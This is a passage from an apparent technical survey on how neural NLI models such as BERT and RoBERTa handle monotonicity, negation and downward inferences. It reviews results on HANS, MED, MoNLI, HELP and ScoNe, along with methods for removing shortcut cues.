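The study also shows that a HANS score from a single training run can be unrepresentative. BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap in the original paper, but the mean across the study's 100 runs was 28%. The near-zero scores on passives are much more reliable, since all 100 runs had them.

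### Scrambled sentences

If a model relies mainly on which words occur, shuffling them should make little difference. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MultiNLI. They made 100 scrambled versions of each test pair, moving every word in both sentences, and counted how often the model still chose the original pair's correct label.

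When RoBERTa labelled a MultiNLI pair correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 71% of the versions with scrambled word order, usually with high confidence. Guessing would give 33%, and a model that ignored word order completely would give 100%. RoBERTa also labelled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs, but this figure is less informative because a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

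Sinha and colleagues selected 200 scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Two human experts scored 58% and 38% on these pairs, but the selection biases the comparison in RoBERTa's favour.

A scrambled sentence has no clear meaning, so accepting one isn't exactly a mistake. But natural logic depends on scope, and scrambled words don't show what a "not" applies to. Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one accepted scrambled version fell from 98% to 33%, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. The training may only have taught the model to recognise scrambled text, without changing how it uses word order in normal sentences.

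### Why the cues fail in downward contexts

In the table, the length cue means answering "entailment" if the hypothesis is shorter than the premise and "non-entailment" if it is longer. This fits upward contexts, where dropping a modifier preserves truth and adding one usually doesn't. "No" reverses the correct answers, but the length cue still gives the same answers as before. The negation cue means answering "contradiction", which counts as non-entailment in a two-label test, if the hypothesis has a negation.

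| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Length cue | Negation cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some new workers joined | Some workers joined | entailment | entailment | no prediction |
| Some workers joined | Some new workers joined | non-entailment | non-entailment | no prediction |
| No new workers joined | No workers joined | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |
| No workers joined | No new workers joined | entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |

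The last row is the typical valid downward inference, and it goes wrong in several ways at once:

1. The hypothesis is longer than the premise, which in SNLI suggests "neutral".
2. The extra word is a modifier, which also suggests "neutral".
3. "New" doesn't occur in the premise, so the lexical overlap heuristic gives no support for "entailment".
4. The hypothesis contains "no", which suggests "contradiction".

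In the third row the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer too, since every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

When two sentences differ by only one noun, a model can't use length as a cue. But the workers who wrote the examples often replaced a word like "dog" with "animal", so a model can often answer correctly by labeling a sentence as entailed whenever it has the more general word.

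Sentence pairs with "and" and "or" can show whether a model relies on sentence length or on the direction of the context. Adding "or danced" to "Every man sang" is valid and makes the sentence longer, although the context is upward. Under "not many", dropping one side of an "or" is valid and makes the sentence shorter, although the context is downward. Yanaka and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on MultiNLI on such pairs. On pairs with "or", it scored 4.2% in upward contexts and 80.4% in downward ones. On pairs with "and", where the shorter sentence follows in upward contexts, it scored 94.3% in upward contexts and 24.5% in downward ones. The model scored well only where the shorter sentence followed from the longer one. Each score comes from only 96 to 175 pairs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

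### How rare the missing examples were

Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among the 392,702 pairs in MultiNLI's training set. One was from "No racin' on the Range" to "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". They suggest that people seldom draw such inferences unless the context has made the extra detail relevant.

Only 38 pairs in SNLI have negation in both sentences, but Geiger and colleagues counted about 18,000 such pairs in MultiNLI, roughly 4% of the corpus. Even so, adding MultiNLI to the training data barely changed their models' results on MoNLI. Yanaka and colleagues counted 1,700 pairs with "no" or "never" in both sentences and found that most were not downward inferences.

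Entailments with a negated hypothesis were also scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training split of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 (0.7%) are entailments whose hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". This group includes every valid inference in the split from one "no" sentence to another.

### Attempts to remove the cues

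Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples to remove shortcuts can create new ones. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then predicts neutral and entailed labels instead. Another approach had people make small edits to existing pairs so that the label changed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no benefit from this over ordinary data.

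Other methods change the training instead of the data. *DBR* (2025) masks the words that serve as shortcuts and trains the model to give similar answers with and without them. In a product of experts, researchers first build a biased model, for instance one that is given only the hypothesis. During training, they multiply its probability for each label by the main model's. The main model has little to learn from examples that the biased model gets right with confidence, so it learns mostly from the others. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

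The gains on SNLI can be small. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the method cut agreement with the biased model from 49.85% to 45.00%. Agreement is also an imprecise measure, because even a perfect model would agree with the biased one wherever the biased one was right.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used HANS to compare several methods on BERT trained on MultiNLI. The entailment scores below are calculated from the paper's overall and non-entailment scores, since HANS has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments.

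| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 98.0% | 20.0% |
| Product of experts, with the HANS cues specified in advance | 83.3% | 81.1% | 58.5% |
| Product of experts, with a weak model as the biased one | 82.5% | 90.3% | 29.3% |
| Extra weight on examples that a first model got wrong | 79.7% | 82.8% | 33.8% |
| Added rewrites of training pairs | 84.5% | 97.7% | 31.7% |

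The best method nearly tripled accuracy on non-entailments, but it required knowing the cues in advance and lost 17 points on entailments. Part of its gain therefore came from answering "non-entailment" more often, not from telling the two apart. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which LEACE, a method that erases information about the cue from a model's internal states, raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 10% to 50%, while accuracy on entailments fell to 72%.

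Removing one cue can also make a model rely more visibly on another. In Alavi's simplified linear model, an answer is correct when the strength of the real rule plus the cues that agree with it exceeds the strength of the cues that disagree. In "No new workers joined" / "No workers joined", the negation cue is right and the length cue is wrong. If the rule has strength 1, the negation cue 2 and the length cue 2.5, the total is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the answer is correct. Without the negation cue, the total is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the answer is wrong, even though the model is less biased. Similarly, when a method countered BERT's cues one at a time, the first step lowered the overall HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, and the score reached 62.3% only after the method countered more cues.

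Automatic methods also tended to miss the cues that matter most here. Alavi had a language model look for shortcuts in BERT's mistakes, and it never proposed word overlap. When the same model rewrote training pairs, at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailments whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. The generated data had much the same shortage of such pairs as the crowd workers' data.

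Alavi also prompted that model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer HANS without any training on MultiNLI. It scored 88.9% on the non-entailments and about 75% on the entailments, so unlike BERT, it erred more often on the entailments. Qwen2.5-7B is much larger than BERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, but evidently not every language model starts with a bias towards accepting overlapping sentences.

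## How trained models score on monotonicity tests

Researchers first tested neural models on monotonicity problems from small, hand-made collections. Yanaka and colleagues found 37 suitable single-premise problems in FraCaS and 93 in the GLUE diagnostic set. These are enough to reveal a failure but too few to show which operators or replacements cause it.

*GLUE* (2018) introduced the diagnostic set alongside a benchmark of nine language tasks. The pairs were made by slightly editing sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers. Each pair was labelled in both directions, which gave 1,100 examples. In one pair, the first sentence says the timing of a meeting "has not been set" and the second says it "has not been considered". The second sentence entails the first, but the first does not entail the second.

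Each model's score is the correlation between its predicted labels and the correct ones, multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Models trained on the benchmark's tasks scored between −3 and 12 on the downward items. Their predictions followed a pattern even though these scores are close to chance. The models treated a replaced or deleted word as a signal of entailment and got the direction wrong, as if the word were in an upward context.

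BERT came out a few months later, and its scores were more extreme. In *HELP*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) trained BERT and two older kinds of network, BiLSTM and ESIM, on MultiNLI. BiLSTM reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and ESIM also aligns the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

| Model | GLUE upward (30 items), correlation × 100 | GLUE downward (30 items), correlation × 100 | FraCaS quantifiers (80 items), accuracy |
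|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50.4 | −67.5 | 65.0% |
| BiLSTM, with attention and pretrained word vectors | 22.2 | −9.4 | 68.9% |
| ESIM | 14.9 | −14.0 | 47.5% |

Guessing or always giving the same answer produces a correlation of about 0. BERT scored −67.5 on downward items, which means its answers tended to be the opposite of the correct ones. It also scored the highest of the three models on upward items. *GLUE* warns against comparing scores between categories because the items were hand-picked, but a strongly negative score is informative on its own. The main weakness of this score is that it is based on 30 items.

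### Building MED

Yanaka and colleagues built MED to provide more items and more varied ones. They wanted naturally worded sentences, but they couldn't expect crowd workers to understand polarity, so they divided the work between people and software:

1. A parser and a polarity-marking program, ccg2mono, processed sentences from an annotated collection called the Parallel Meaning Bank. The researchers selected 1,485 premises with an upward phrase to edit and 1,982 with a downward one.
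2. Workers saw a premise with that phrase underlined and wrote three more specific replacements for it. They could add a modifier, add a phrase with "and", or choose a narrower word. This produced 15,339 hypotheses.
3. The monotonicity rule supplied the label.
4. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs where all three agreed with the computed label.
5. Where possible, the researchers also swapped the premise and hypothesis and reversed the label. They didn't do this with synonyms such as "child" and "kid", because each sentence then entails the other.

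The crowdsourced part has 4,068 pairs. Another 1,184 came from 11 linguistics publications, and the FraCaS and GLUE problems brought the total to 5,382.

| Context | Entailment | Non-entailment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 | 1,820 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 | 3,270 |
| Neither | 15 | 277 | 292 |

The labels are unbalanced within each direction because, in about two thirds of the crowdsourced pairs, the hypothesis is the more specific sentence.

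Tags mark six features of the items: word relations such as "tenors" and "male singers", "and", "or", conditionals, words like "any" and "ever", and positions under more than one downward operator. In one of the 240 items with the last tag, the premise is "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors", and the hypothesis replaces "tenors" with "male singers". The hypothesis follows because "none" and "fewer than three" each flip the direction of inference, which puts "tenors" in an upward position, where a more general phrase can replace it.

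### Scores on MED

Yanaka and colleagues tested five kinds of model. BiMPM, ESIM and DeComp match words or phrases across the two sentences in different ways, and KIM adds word relations from a knowledge base. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the label counts.

| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
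| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% | 48.0% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| DeComp | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% | 51.4% |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% | 54.6% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| Always "non-entailment" | – | 65.5% | 36.6% | 49.6% |
| Always "entailment" | – | 34.5% | 63.4% | 50.4% |

Models that did better on upward items generally did worse on downward items, which is the pattern expected of models that ignore polarity. ESIM, however, beat DeComp on both. KIM scored only 30.3% on downward items despite its extra lexical knowledge.

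MED's labels are unbalanced, so the formulas for balanced tests don't apply directly. A model that always answers "non-entailment" scores 65.5% on upward items and 36.6% on downward items, which is almost what the formula predicts for a model that uses some word relations and ignores polarity. If a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its expected score is between 34.5% and 65.5% on upward items and between 36.6% and 63.4% on downward items, however often it answers "entailment". BiMPM and the SNLI-trained BERT fall inside both ranges, so little can be inferred from their scores about how they chose their answers. KIM and the MultiNLI-trained BERT score well above the upward range and well below the downward one, so their answers on downward items depended on something relevant to the label, but in the wrong direction.

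The items from publications allow a cleaner comparison because their labels are nearly balanced (305 entailments to 299 non-entailments in upward contexts, 201 to 219 in downward ones). The MultiNLI-trained BERT scored 74.5% on the upward items and 33.8% on the downward ones. The formula predicts a downward score of 25.5% for a model with the same upward score that ignores polarity completely. A score of 33.8% corresponds to reversing the relation about 17% of the time. This estimate is rough because the upward and downward items use different words.

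Shortcuts other than ignoring the operator could also produce these scores. Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI hypotheses without their premises, and it scored 24.4% on MED. Reversing every answer on this two-label test would give 75.6%, so the hypotheses do contain information about the labels, although Yanaka and colleagues concluded that MED can't be solved from the hypotheses alone. The cues in MED's hypotheses seem to point the opposite way from those in MultiNLI.

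On downward items, the model without premises scored 18.3%, close to the full model's 22.8%. So some of the full model's errors may come from responding to the hypothesis alone, for example by rejecting it because it is long or contains "no". On upward items, the model without premises scored only 34.3%, so the full model evidently used the premise there.

Scores for different kinds of item also suggest that added words mattered. BERT scored 18.8% on the 2,793 downward items that don't depend on word relations, such as those that add a modifier, and 46.1% on the 477 that do. It scored 74.2% on the items with more than one downward operator. The correct direction for those items is upward, so a model that ignored the operators would also do well, and the score isn't evidence that BERT counted the flips. BERT scored 52.7% on the items with neither direction, where almost every correct answer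 is "non-entailment".

### Replacing "few" with "a few"

A more direct test is to change the operator and see whether the model's answer changes. Yanaka and colleagues noticed that 148 of the 394 problems that every model got wrong were downward inferences with "few". One premise was "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers", which entails that few of them had some typical readers. In one version they replaced "few" with "a few", which is upward, and in another they removed it. BERT gave the same answers as before.

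On these items BERT ignored the difference between "few" and "a few". If it had been applying a rule inconsistently, at least some of its answers would have changed. Linguists disagree about "few", but only about its effect on the noun it attaches to. That disagreement doesn't explain the result in the example, where the edit is in the verb phrase and "few" is downward monotone on either account.

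The test has two limitations. The researchers chose problems that BERT had already got wrong, so the test overrepresents items where BERT was most likely to be ignoring "few". Also, "few" differs from the upward-monotone "a few" only by lacking "a", so the result may not carry over to more noticeable operators such as "not".

### MoNLI

MoNLI contains 2,678 noun replacements and tests only "not". Unlike MED, it has balanced labels. Geiger and colleagues took the sentences from SNLI's training set, used only replacement nouns that also occur there, and discarded any sentence that sounded unnatural. Unfamiliar words or sentence structures therefore can't explain a failure by a model trained on SNLI.

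They tested BERT, ESIM, a plain BiLSTM and CBOW, a simple model that combines a sentence's word vectors without regard to their order. All four were trained only on SNLI. If a model ignores polarity, its accuracy on the items with "not" should be 1 minus its accuracy on the items without it.

| Model | SNLI test set | MoNLI without "not" | Predicted with "not" if polarity is ignored | Actual score with "not" |
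|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 13.4% | 39.4% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 37.9% |
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 22.9% |

BERT's score is close to the prediction. It got about 26 of the 1,202 negated items (2.2%) right, where the formula predicts about 67, and the choice of nouns could explain a gap that small. Lapses in applying a correct rule can't explain such a low score. Treating negation as a sign of contradiction can't explain it either, at least if contradiction counts as non-entailment, because a model that rejected every hypothesis containing "not" would score 50%.

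That condition matters because MoNLI's own labels are "entailment" and "neutral". If BERT had answered "contradiction" to every negated item and the scoring had counted this as wrong even on neutral items, it would have scored zero. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022) provide a check in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, where they also tested an SNLI-trained BERT but merged contradiction and neutral into non-entailment. It scored 53.0% on the whole of MoNLI, which is the average of 94.4% and 2.2% weighted by the number of items. If BERT had answered "contradiction" throughout the negated half, merging the labels would have raised the total to about 75%.

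ESIM and BiLSTM scored higher than the prediction, so "not" must have had some effect on them. If it sometimes made them reverse the relation, the formula gives a probability of reversal of 0.36 for ESIM and 0.24 for BiLSTM. But they would get the same scores without reversing anything if "not" made them answer "non-entailment" on 71% of the negated items for ESIM and 48% for BiLSTM, and they ignored polarity on the rest. SNLI's workers often used negation to write contradictions, so this explanation is at least as plausible as a reversal rule that works a quarter or a third of the time.

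CBOW's score is below the prediction, and the formula gives a probability of −0.43, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. If CBOW ignored polarity, it would have to identify the word relation in 77% of the negated items but only 65% of the others. The nouns in the negated items may be easier. Or CBOW may have favoured one answer on the items without "not", so that its score there understated how many word relations it could identify, and "not" may have offset this bias. Separate scores for the two labels would help to settle the question.

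Geiger and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the word relations but had not learned that "not" reverses them. The evidence is very strong for BERT and weaker for the others, especially CBOW, whose 64.6% on the easier half shows that it had only partly learned the word relations. The evidence also covers only one operator. BERT's 46.1% on MED's downward items with word relations could be an average over operators it handles and operators it ignores.

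### Systems that compute polarity

One possible explanation for low scores is that the tests are at fault, either because the labels are inconsistent or because the items require knowledge that the sentences don't supply. A program that applies the monotonicity rules explicitly can test this. Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, describe a program that searches for a series of valid edits leading from the premise to the hypothesis:

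1. It marks the polarity of each word in the premise.
2. It replaces words as their polarity allows, using WordNet and another database, ConceptNet. The researchers wrote some relations by hand, such as that "all" is stronger than "most" and "most" is stronger than "some".
3. It deletes or inserts modifiers by the same rule, taking the ones to insert from the hypothesis.
4. It uses ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to recognise paraphrases such as "tall man" and "man who is tall".
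5. If some series of edits reaches the hypothesis, it answers "entailment". For MED, any other outcome counts as non-entailment.

NeuralLog scored 91.4% on MED's upward items, 93.9% on the downward ones and 93.4% overall. Polarity, word relations and some paraphrasing are therefore enough to answer over 90% of the items, so noisy labels can't explain BERT's score of 22.8%. The similar upward and downward scores also show that downward items aren't harder for a system that has the rule.

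The result is weaker evidence that MED's labels are right, because the monotonicity rules generated most of them and NeuralLog applies the same rules. NeuralLog marks polarity with a different program from ccg2mono, which was used to build MED, but Moss co-wrote both NeuralLog and ccg2mono. High agreement shows that two implementations of one theory mostly produce the same labels. The human judgments in step 4 of MED's construction are better evidence that the theory matches how people understand the sentences.

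The theory is unsettled for some words. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that semanticists disagree about how to classify "only", and that "many" can mean either a large number or a large proportion. On items with these words, a program can match the computed label only by making the same choice as the people who built the test.

Success on MED also doesn't show that a system is good at inference in general. Most pairs in MED differ by a single edit, which suits programs that work by editing. On SICK, which has more rewording, such programs tend to be precise but miss many entailments. *LangPro* (Abzianidze, 2017) describes a theorem prover for natural logic that reached 98% precision on SICK but only 58% recall. Similarly, the program in *MonaLog* was right 98.5% of the time when it answered "entailment" on a corrected version of SICK, but it often failed to recognise a conclusion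 written in different syntax. On the original version it scored 77.2% overall, against 86.7% for a BERT trained on SICK.

NeuralLog's paraphrase component was meant to fix this. The full system scored 90.3% on SICK, compared with 71.4% without the paraphrase component and 74.7% without the monotonicity components. Chen and colleagues ran these comparisons only on SICK, so the results don't show how much each component contributed on MED.

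A much cruder program can also recover most of MED's directions. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a fixed list of operators and a parser to estimate each operator's scope, without working out how nested operators combine. After Choi revised the rules twice against MED, the program matched MED's direction on 88.3% of the items. A model could therefore score well on MED by learning a list of negative words and reversing the word relation whenever one governs the edit. This shortcut would be better than BERT's but would still fail on "Not all new workers joined", where two operators cancel out.

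None of these programs learned polarity from examples, so their success doesn't show that a neural network could. Feng and colleagues come closer to testing what the trained models lacked. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, judge only the relation between each phrase of the hypothesis and the premise. A separate parser supplied the polarity, and fixed rules reversed and combined the relations. This system and an ordinary GPT-2 both trained on SNLI:

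| Model | SNLI | MED | MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 89.5% | 44.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-2 with polarity and combination rules supplied | 87.5% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

The improvement is what we would expect if the ordinary model could judge the word relations but didn't reverse them. But besides adding polarity, the researchers created extra training pairs by swapping the sentences of existing entailments, which taught the system to recognise when one phrase is more specific than the other. Without those pairs, its scores fell to 54.7% on MED and 74.7% on MoNLI, so a good part of the gain came from better judgments about the phrases themselves.

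## What happens when the missing examples are added to training

Standard training data contain very few downward inferences, so researchers have added more in various ways and tested the models again. Scores on downward items usually rose sharply, but it is harder to tell what the models learned from the added examples.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed using it as a diagnostic. The researcher starts with a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set, fine-tunes it on a small number of challenge examples, and then tests it on both sets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

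- **The challenge score rises to about the level of the original score, which holds steady.** The original training data lacked the relevant examples, and the model could learn from them.
- **Neither score changes.** The model has a weakness that a little extra data doesn't fix.
- **The original score falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because their labels occur in different proportions or because a cue works in only one of them.

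ESIM and DeComp, two models trained on MultiNLI, were given extra training on examples from five "stress tests". One of the tests adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, and the word "not" pushes models towards answering "contradiction". After training on 100 examples from this test, ESIM had recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy and still did well on MultiNLI. On a test with misspelled words, neither model improved much.

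ESIM could recover on the negation test just by learning to ignore one fixed phrase, so its recovery doesn't show that it learned anything about negation. Similarly, ESIM closed the gap on a numerical reasoning test with 100 examples, but Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" would get 82% of the items right without any arithmetic. They also warn that if most challenge examples have the same label, fine-tuning may only teach the model to give that label.

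*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested fine-tuned models on data that differed from the extra training examples in one controlled respect. After training to compare numbers between 30 and 49, BERT did much better on that range than on others, where its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, so it had probably memorised pairs of numbers. But after training on pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", it did about as well on verbs missing from the extra examples as on verbs in them. When extra examples restore a model's score, the model may therefore have learned either a general rule or a narrow one.

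### HELP

Yanaka and colleagues built HELP, a set of about 36,000 sentence pairs, to supply the missing monotonicity examples. A program took sentences containing operators such as "every", "no" and "if" from the Parallel Meaning Bank and used the grammatical annotations to work out polarity. It then replaced a word with a more general or more specific one, or deleted a modifier or a phrase joined by "and" or "or". The polarity determined the label. HELP has 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward ones. The researchers checked 500 pairs and found 146 unnatural, including one with the premise "You have no driving happening".

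They trained BERT on MultiNLI with and without HELP and tested both versions on MED.

| MED items | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.7% | 71.6% |
| Upward | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| Downward | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| More than one downward operator | 74.2% | 28.7% |
| Upward, with "or" | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Downward, with "or" | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Upward, with "and" | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Downward, with "and" | 24.5% | 40.6% |
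| Downward, in conditionals | 15.8% | 20.0% |

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.6% to 84.4%, so by Liu and colleagues' criteria much of the original failure was due to missing data. The content of the new examples mattered more than their number. Yanaka and colleagues also added 500,000 pairs of sentences with several quantifiers, which didn't involve replacing words with more general or specific ones. These pairs raised BERT's correlation on the GLUE downward items only from −67.5 to −49.3, whereas HELP raised it to 29.8.

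The losses in the table suggest that BERT hadn't learned the full rule. Before training on HELP, it had probably got most of the items with more than one downward operator right by ignoring the operators. After training, it scored 28.7% on them, close to the 25.8% it would have scored by reversing all its earlier answers. We would expect this from a model that reverses the direction once when it finds a downward operator and doesn't count how many there are. HELP contains at least some sentences with two operators, such as "If there's no water, there's no whisky", so a complete absence of such sentences from training can't explain the low score.

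The items with "or" suggest that BERT learned a cruder preference for longer conclusions in downward contexts. This preference gives the right answer when the edit adds a modifier, but the shorter sentence follows when the edit involves "or". Only 438 of HELP's pairs are in its "or" category, so BERT saw few counterexamples.

Accuracy on all four rows for "and" and "or" changed as it would if BERT had become more willing to accept longer hypotheses. It rose where the longer sentence follows from the shorter one and fell where the shorter follows from the longer. A model that had learned polarity would have improved or held steady on all four. BERT had apparently replaced one directional preference with another, but only in part. Its upward accuracy fell by less than seven points overall, so it must have been taking the operator into account to some extent.

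Accuracy changed similarly on the items from linguistics publications, whose labels are nearly balanced. It rose from 33.8% to 69.5% on the downward items and fell from 74.5% to 60.8% on the upward ones. The formula for the probability of reversal gives an impossible value of 1.4 here, so one of its assumptions has failed, most likely the assumption that the model never reverses the relation in upward contexts.

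Yanaka and colleagues examined 68 problems from GLUE and FraCaS that every model got wrong, whatever its training data. In 44 of them, the hypothesis used only words from the premise but didn't follow from it, as in "He is either in London or in Paris" and "He is in London". In another 13, the hypothesis added words but did follow. HELP has about 21,000 problems with these patterns, so the researchers doubted that a lack of data was to blame. But HELP may still include few problems with the same operators as the ones the models got wrong.

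### Changing the mix of upward and downward examples

Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on between 50 and 5,000 HELP examples from one direction at a time. More upward examples raised its upward accuracy and lowered its downward accuracy, and more downward examples had the opposite effect. This is expected because a training set with only one direction contains no evidence that the operator matters.

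The mixed training sets are more informative because they show that the operator matters. A model that had learned the rule from such a set should do well in both directions, unless one of them is very rare. With the total fixed at 5,000 examples, BERT instead did better on upward items when most of the examples were upward and better on downward items when most were downward. The researchers concluded that accuracy depended on which direction was in the majority. They suggested that MultiNLI, which has few downward inferences, acted as a "buffer" when they combined it with HELP.

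Rozanova and colleagues took a RoBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI and fine-tuned it on HELP alone. Its accuracy on MED's downward items rose from 25.8% to 86.3%, but its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.5% on the upward items and from 94.1% to 82.7% on MultiNLI.

They also tried teaching polarity directly. Before the HELP training, they trained RoBERTa to label contexts such as "Every x laughed" as upward or downward, and it reached an F1 score of 97.6% on contexts it hadn't seen. Yet after the HELP training it scored 65.2% on MED's upward items and 85.1% on the downward ones, about the same as without the extra step. Evidently, a model that can classify a context won't necessarily use the classification when judging entailment. The later training may also have overwritten some of what RoBERTa had learned, or MED's contexts may be harder to classify than HELP's.

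### Nouns never seen under negation

A model trained and tested on the same nouns can memorise the answer for each pair. Geiger and colleagues prevented this by splitting the negated half of MoNLI by noun. They fine-tuned models on 1,002 items about things such as trees, boats and fruit, then tested them on 200 items about other things, mainly dogs and buildings. To succeed, a model had to combine information about the test nouns from its earlier training with what it had learned from the fine-tuning items. For each model, the researchers kept the version with the best average score on SNLI and the negated items.

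| Model | Negated items with new nouns | SNLI before fine-tuning | SNLI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| ESIM | 96.2% | 87.9% | 56.9% |
| BiLSTM | 93.5% | 81.6% | 74.6% |
| CBOW | 95.5% | 78.9% | 65.9% |

BERT scored 2.2% on the negated items before fine-tuning. Afterward it got most of them right and lost almost nothing on SNLI, as expected if it had failed because its training data lacked such examples. ESIM scored higher on the negated items but lost 31 points on SNLI, so it seems to have replaced much of what it had learned instead of adding to it.

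The models' knowledge of the nouns came from pretraining, since sentences about trees and boats can't teach a model that a dog is an animal. BERT scored 96.7% even without training on SNLI, and ESIM scored 98.0% when it started from pretrained word vectors. Without pretraining, BERT scored 62.3% and ESIM 35.5%. BERT's 62.3% suggests that the items also contain some cues unrelated to word meaning.

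Geiger and colleagues themselves consider this behavioural evidence weak, and the design gives another reason for caution. All the fine-tuning items had "not" governing the noun, so a model could get them right by accepting a hypothesis whenever its noun was more specific than the premise's. The BERT model that was not trained on SNLI saw no inference examples without negation. Its score of 96.7% therefore shows that it could generalise to new nouns, but not that it had learned how "not" affects entailment. The other BERT model's stable SNLI score is better evidence that it reversed the relation only under negation, but this evidence is limited because few SNLI pairs differ by a single word.

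She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) checked this more directly in *ScoNe*. They rewrote MoNLI's negated items so that zero, one or two negations governed the noun. In some versions a negation appeared elsewhere in the sentence, as in "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT that had already been trained on MultiNLI and two other NLI datasets.

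| Negation in the sentence | Before | After MoNLI | After MoNLI and ScoNe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 96.2% | 100% |
| One, not governing the noun | 86.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| One, governing the noun | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, both governing the noun | 91.0% | 8.9% | 100% |

After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa did not reverse every answer and mostly ignored a "not" that didn't govern the noun, so it had learned more than a preference for specific words. But it treated two negations like one, as BERT did after training on HELP. MoNLI's negated items have only one negation governing the noun, so they can't show whether two negations cancel. Training on ScoNe examples removed the error, although a model could also have done this by recognising phrases typical of the double-negation examples, such as "There is no way that", instead of counting negations.

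### Semantic fragments

A semantic fragment is a small part of a language with exact rules, from which a program can generate sentences and labels. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) built eight. Six test basic logic, such as conditionals, counting and comparatives, and two test monotonicity. The monotonicity sentences are about animals and use a vocabulary of 119 words. One premise is "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced". The simpler monotonicity fragment has five quantifiers, with at most one relative clause per example, and the harder one has 14 quantifiers, with up to three relative clauses.

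The researchers took models already trained on NLI and fine-tuned them on 50 to 3,000 examples from a fragment, often in only a few minutes. For each amount of data, they tried various training settings and kept the model with the best average score on the fragment and the original benchmark. They call this "lossless inoculation", though most models lost some accuracy.

| Model | Monotonicity fragments | Logic fragments | Change on MultiNLI |
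|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.8% | 98.0% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 96.5% | 86.4% | −5.9 points |
| DeComp | 93.5% | 71.7% | −6.7 points |

BERT scored 62.8% on the monotonicity fragments before this training. A BERT model trained on the fragments from scratch also did well on a version with different nouns and verbs, so it hadn't just memorised the vocabulary.

DeComp's score gives reason to doubt that models need to work out polarity to solve the fragments. Richardson and colleagues point out that DeComp isn't sensitive to word order, which probably explains why it never mastered comparatives such as "John is taller than Gordon". Polarity also depends on word order. DeComp scored 93.5% without using word order, so most of the monotonicity items must be solvable without it, and BERT's 97.8% may not show that BERT tracks scope.

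Still, some of the learning carried over to other tests. When Rozanova and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the simpler monotonicity fragment, its accuracy on MoNLI's downward items rose from 5.3% to 79.6%. On MED, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 65.7% on downward items but fell from 82.1% to 74.5% on upward ones. These test sentences are much more varied than the fragment's, so RoBERTa can't have learned only the patterns of one small grammar.

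Training on both monotonicity fragments gave a much worse result. RoBERTa scored exactly 50% on each half of MoNLI, and 35.4% on MED's upward items and 61.8% on its downward ones. A model that always answered "entailment" would score about the same, so RoBERTa had probably learned to give the same answer every time. Richardson and colleagues found that all their models were sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. A failure to improve may therefore reflect the training settings rather than a limit of the model.

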